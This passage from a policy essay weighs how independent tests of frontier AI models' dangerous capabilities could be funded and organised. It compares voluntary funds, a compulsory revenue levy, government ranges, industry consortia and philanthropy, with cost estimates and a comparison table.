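A voluntary fund is weak because companies can leave it. A developer that stops paying still benefits if its rivals' tests make AI safer, and it may leave just after a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie would like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. Under their proposal, companies would not choose their evaluators, which helps, but they would still control whether the fund had any money.

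A compulsory levy would solve that problem. If a law charged AI developers 0.1% of their revenue, and the companies it covered earned a total of $100 billion a year, the levy would raise $100 million a year.

| Revenue | Yield at 0.1% | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500,000 | A little more than the estimated $450,000 in participants' wages for the Cambridge laboratory trial |
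| $15 billion | $15 million | What METR said its three main lines of work could use in 2026 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | More than the $71 million that donors committed to METR over six months |

The lowest figure is the Illinois threshold, so even the smallest developer that the law covers would make a useful contribution without much hardship.

A fund with $100 million a year could afford tests that most evaluators today can't. For 20 tasks that each take 686 hours, three successful human baselines per task would cost about $3.3 million at $50 an hour, including pay for failed attempts. Twenty serious unpublished software flaws might cost $2 million, and grants for 100 people in the ambitious biology trial that Righetti imagined would cost $5 million. The total is about a tenth of the $100 million. It excludes laboratories and staff, but even if the true cost were three times as high,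 most of the money would be left.

Staff would probably be the limiting factor. The blog post *The Auditor*, from thesythesis.ai, argues that anyone qualified to examine an AI developer either came from one or could get a job at one. Hiring 100 engineers at $500,000 each, the salary one start-up offered for building training environments, would use half of the levy. The fund would need to grow over several years and train people, because spending the full amount at once would mostly raise the pay of those who already do the work.

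A levy could be based on revenue, capital spending or training runs. A company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers, so a levy on revenue may reach it late. A levy on capital spending would reach it sooner, although a company that rents its computers may report little such spending. A fee on training runs, like Trout's, follows the creation of new models most closely but would miss dangerous changes that need little computing, such as better tools for an existing model. The best starting point is probably a levy on revenue, which governments can already verify easily, plus a fee on very large training runs for companies that earn little.

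### Governments, consortia and donors

Governments can also pay for tests out of general taxation and build the environments themselves. AISI's ranges are the best argument for this, because AISI used them to test models from several developers and no developer could cancel them. Governments also know things private evaluators don't, such as which weaknesses in a power network matter most or which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

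Government testing depends on ministers, who can cut its budget or lose interest, and on engineers, who are harder to hire on civil service pay. A mistake at one institute can also stop tests, as it did when AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026. Contractors can supply scarce skills, as SpecterOps did for Zero Energy. A second institute with its own ranges would keep some tests running if the first had to stop. A government would also need a law to test a model whose developer refused, because extra money wouldn't give it that right.

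Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, focus more on coordination than on money. They propose a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would decide which tests matter most, accredit evaluators and divide the work. This could prevent several groups from building nearly identical hacking puzzles while no one prepares a laboratory trial. The consortium would also help developers respond together to an alarming result, so a company that paused would be less likely to fall behind its rivals.

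Including developers in a consortium is useful because they know their models best, but it is risky because they would help decide which dangers get attention, and none would be eager to fund a test that all of them might fail. A consortium could let developers advise on security and technical details without giving them a vote on who runs the tests or what gets published. It would also need a source of income. The 2023 plan ended with workshops and a search for funding, so it is better suited to deciding how to spend a levy than to replacing one.

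Philanthropy can fund testing now, without a new law. Donors can pay for tests that no customer wants, and METR's fundraising shows that they sometimes give generously. But a donor may leave, and Leicht also warns of a political risk, because the same donors often fund both evaluators and the groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Even if the tests are good, opponents can argue that the campaigners want a law that would create work for their allies.

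AVERI shows how funding can create apparent conflicts of interest. Fortune lists among its funders Fathom, which campaigns for outside verification, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could use audits to price its policies. AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of the leading AI companies, whereas METR refuses them. None of this proves bias, and AVERI discloses its funders, but a sceptical legislator could still question its independence.

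Leicht would separate the two roles. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with no policy agenda, and governments or civil society groups would hire them and choose the tests. That answers the political objection, but these customers would need a budget, which a levy could provide. Philanthropic money could then go to early and speculative work, such as finding out how to recheck a capability test.

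### Which body should build which test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test. A government can build it alone, build it with contractors, give a grant to an outside group, or leave it to the AI company. The paper applies nine criteria in two steps, first to identify who can build a particular test and then to decide who is suitable. For example, an AI company often has the most skill and the best information about its model, but it also has a conflict of interest.

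The two steps lead to different choices for different dangers. Few organizations outside government can safely build a test that depends on secret knowledge of weapons. A hardened cyber range needs little secret knowledge but requires engineers with rare skills, so a government working with contractors is a good choice. A university or nonprofit with a grant can run a laboratory trial with harmless materials, since it already has laboratories and an ethics board. Developers should keep building the quick tests they run daily during training, because an outsider would slow these down and the results don't need to persuade anyone else.

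Different bodies can build and run a test. For example, a common fund could pay for an environment while a public body assigns someone other than the builder to run it on each new model. The table compares what each arrangement would probably achieve.

| Arrangement | Enough money | Independence from the developer | Speed with new models | Shared environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer hires a licensed verifier** | Probably | Weak | High, if clients want new tests | Rarely |
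| **Developer pays, public body assigns** | Yes, for single tests | Strong | Depends on the number of qualified evaluators | Only with an extra charge |
| **Compulsory insurance** | For insurable losses | Moderate | High for common losses | Possibly, if insurers cooperate |
| **Voluntary fund** | While companies stay | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| **Compulsory levy** | Yes | Strong, if developers don't run the fund | Depends on staff | Yes |
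| **Government-built tests** | Depends on the budget | Strong, except over access | Moderate | Yes |
| **Consortium** | Depends on its members | Moderate | High, because developers share information | Yes |
| **Philanthropy** | For a few evaluators | Strong on money, weak on access | High | Sometimes |

A compulsory levy combined with public assignment of evaluators looks best for the most dangerous capabilities. The levy would pay for the range or the laboratory, and assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. Licensed verifiers hired by developers are good enough for checking paperwork, because a public body can recheck the documents.

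This combination has drawbacks. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A public fund could widen that gap if each new test needed a year of approvals. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology also warn, according to Broadband Breakfast, that outside assessment can produce "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because newcomers can't afford to follow them. A levy on revenue burdens newcomers less than a fixed fee, but the fund would still have to commission tests quickly and accept that some will fail.

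Someone also has to act on the results. Miranda Bogen, one of those researchers, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. The Gujarat experiment supports her argument because accurate reports went to a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or cut off its water and electricity. Today, an evaluator that finds a dangerous capability usually reports it to the developer, which decides what to do next.
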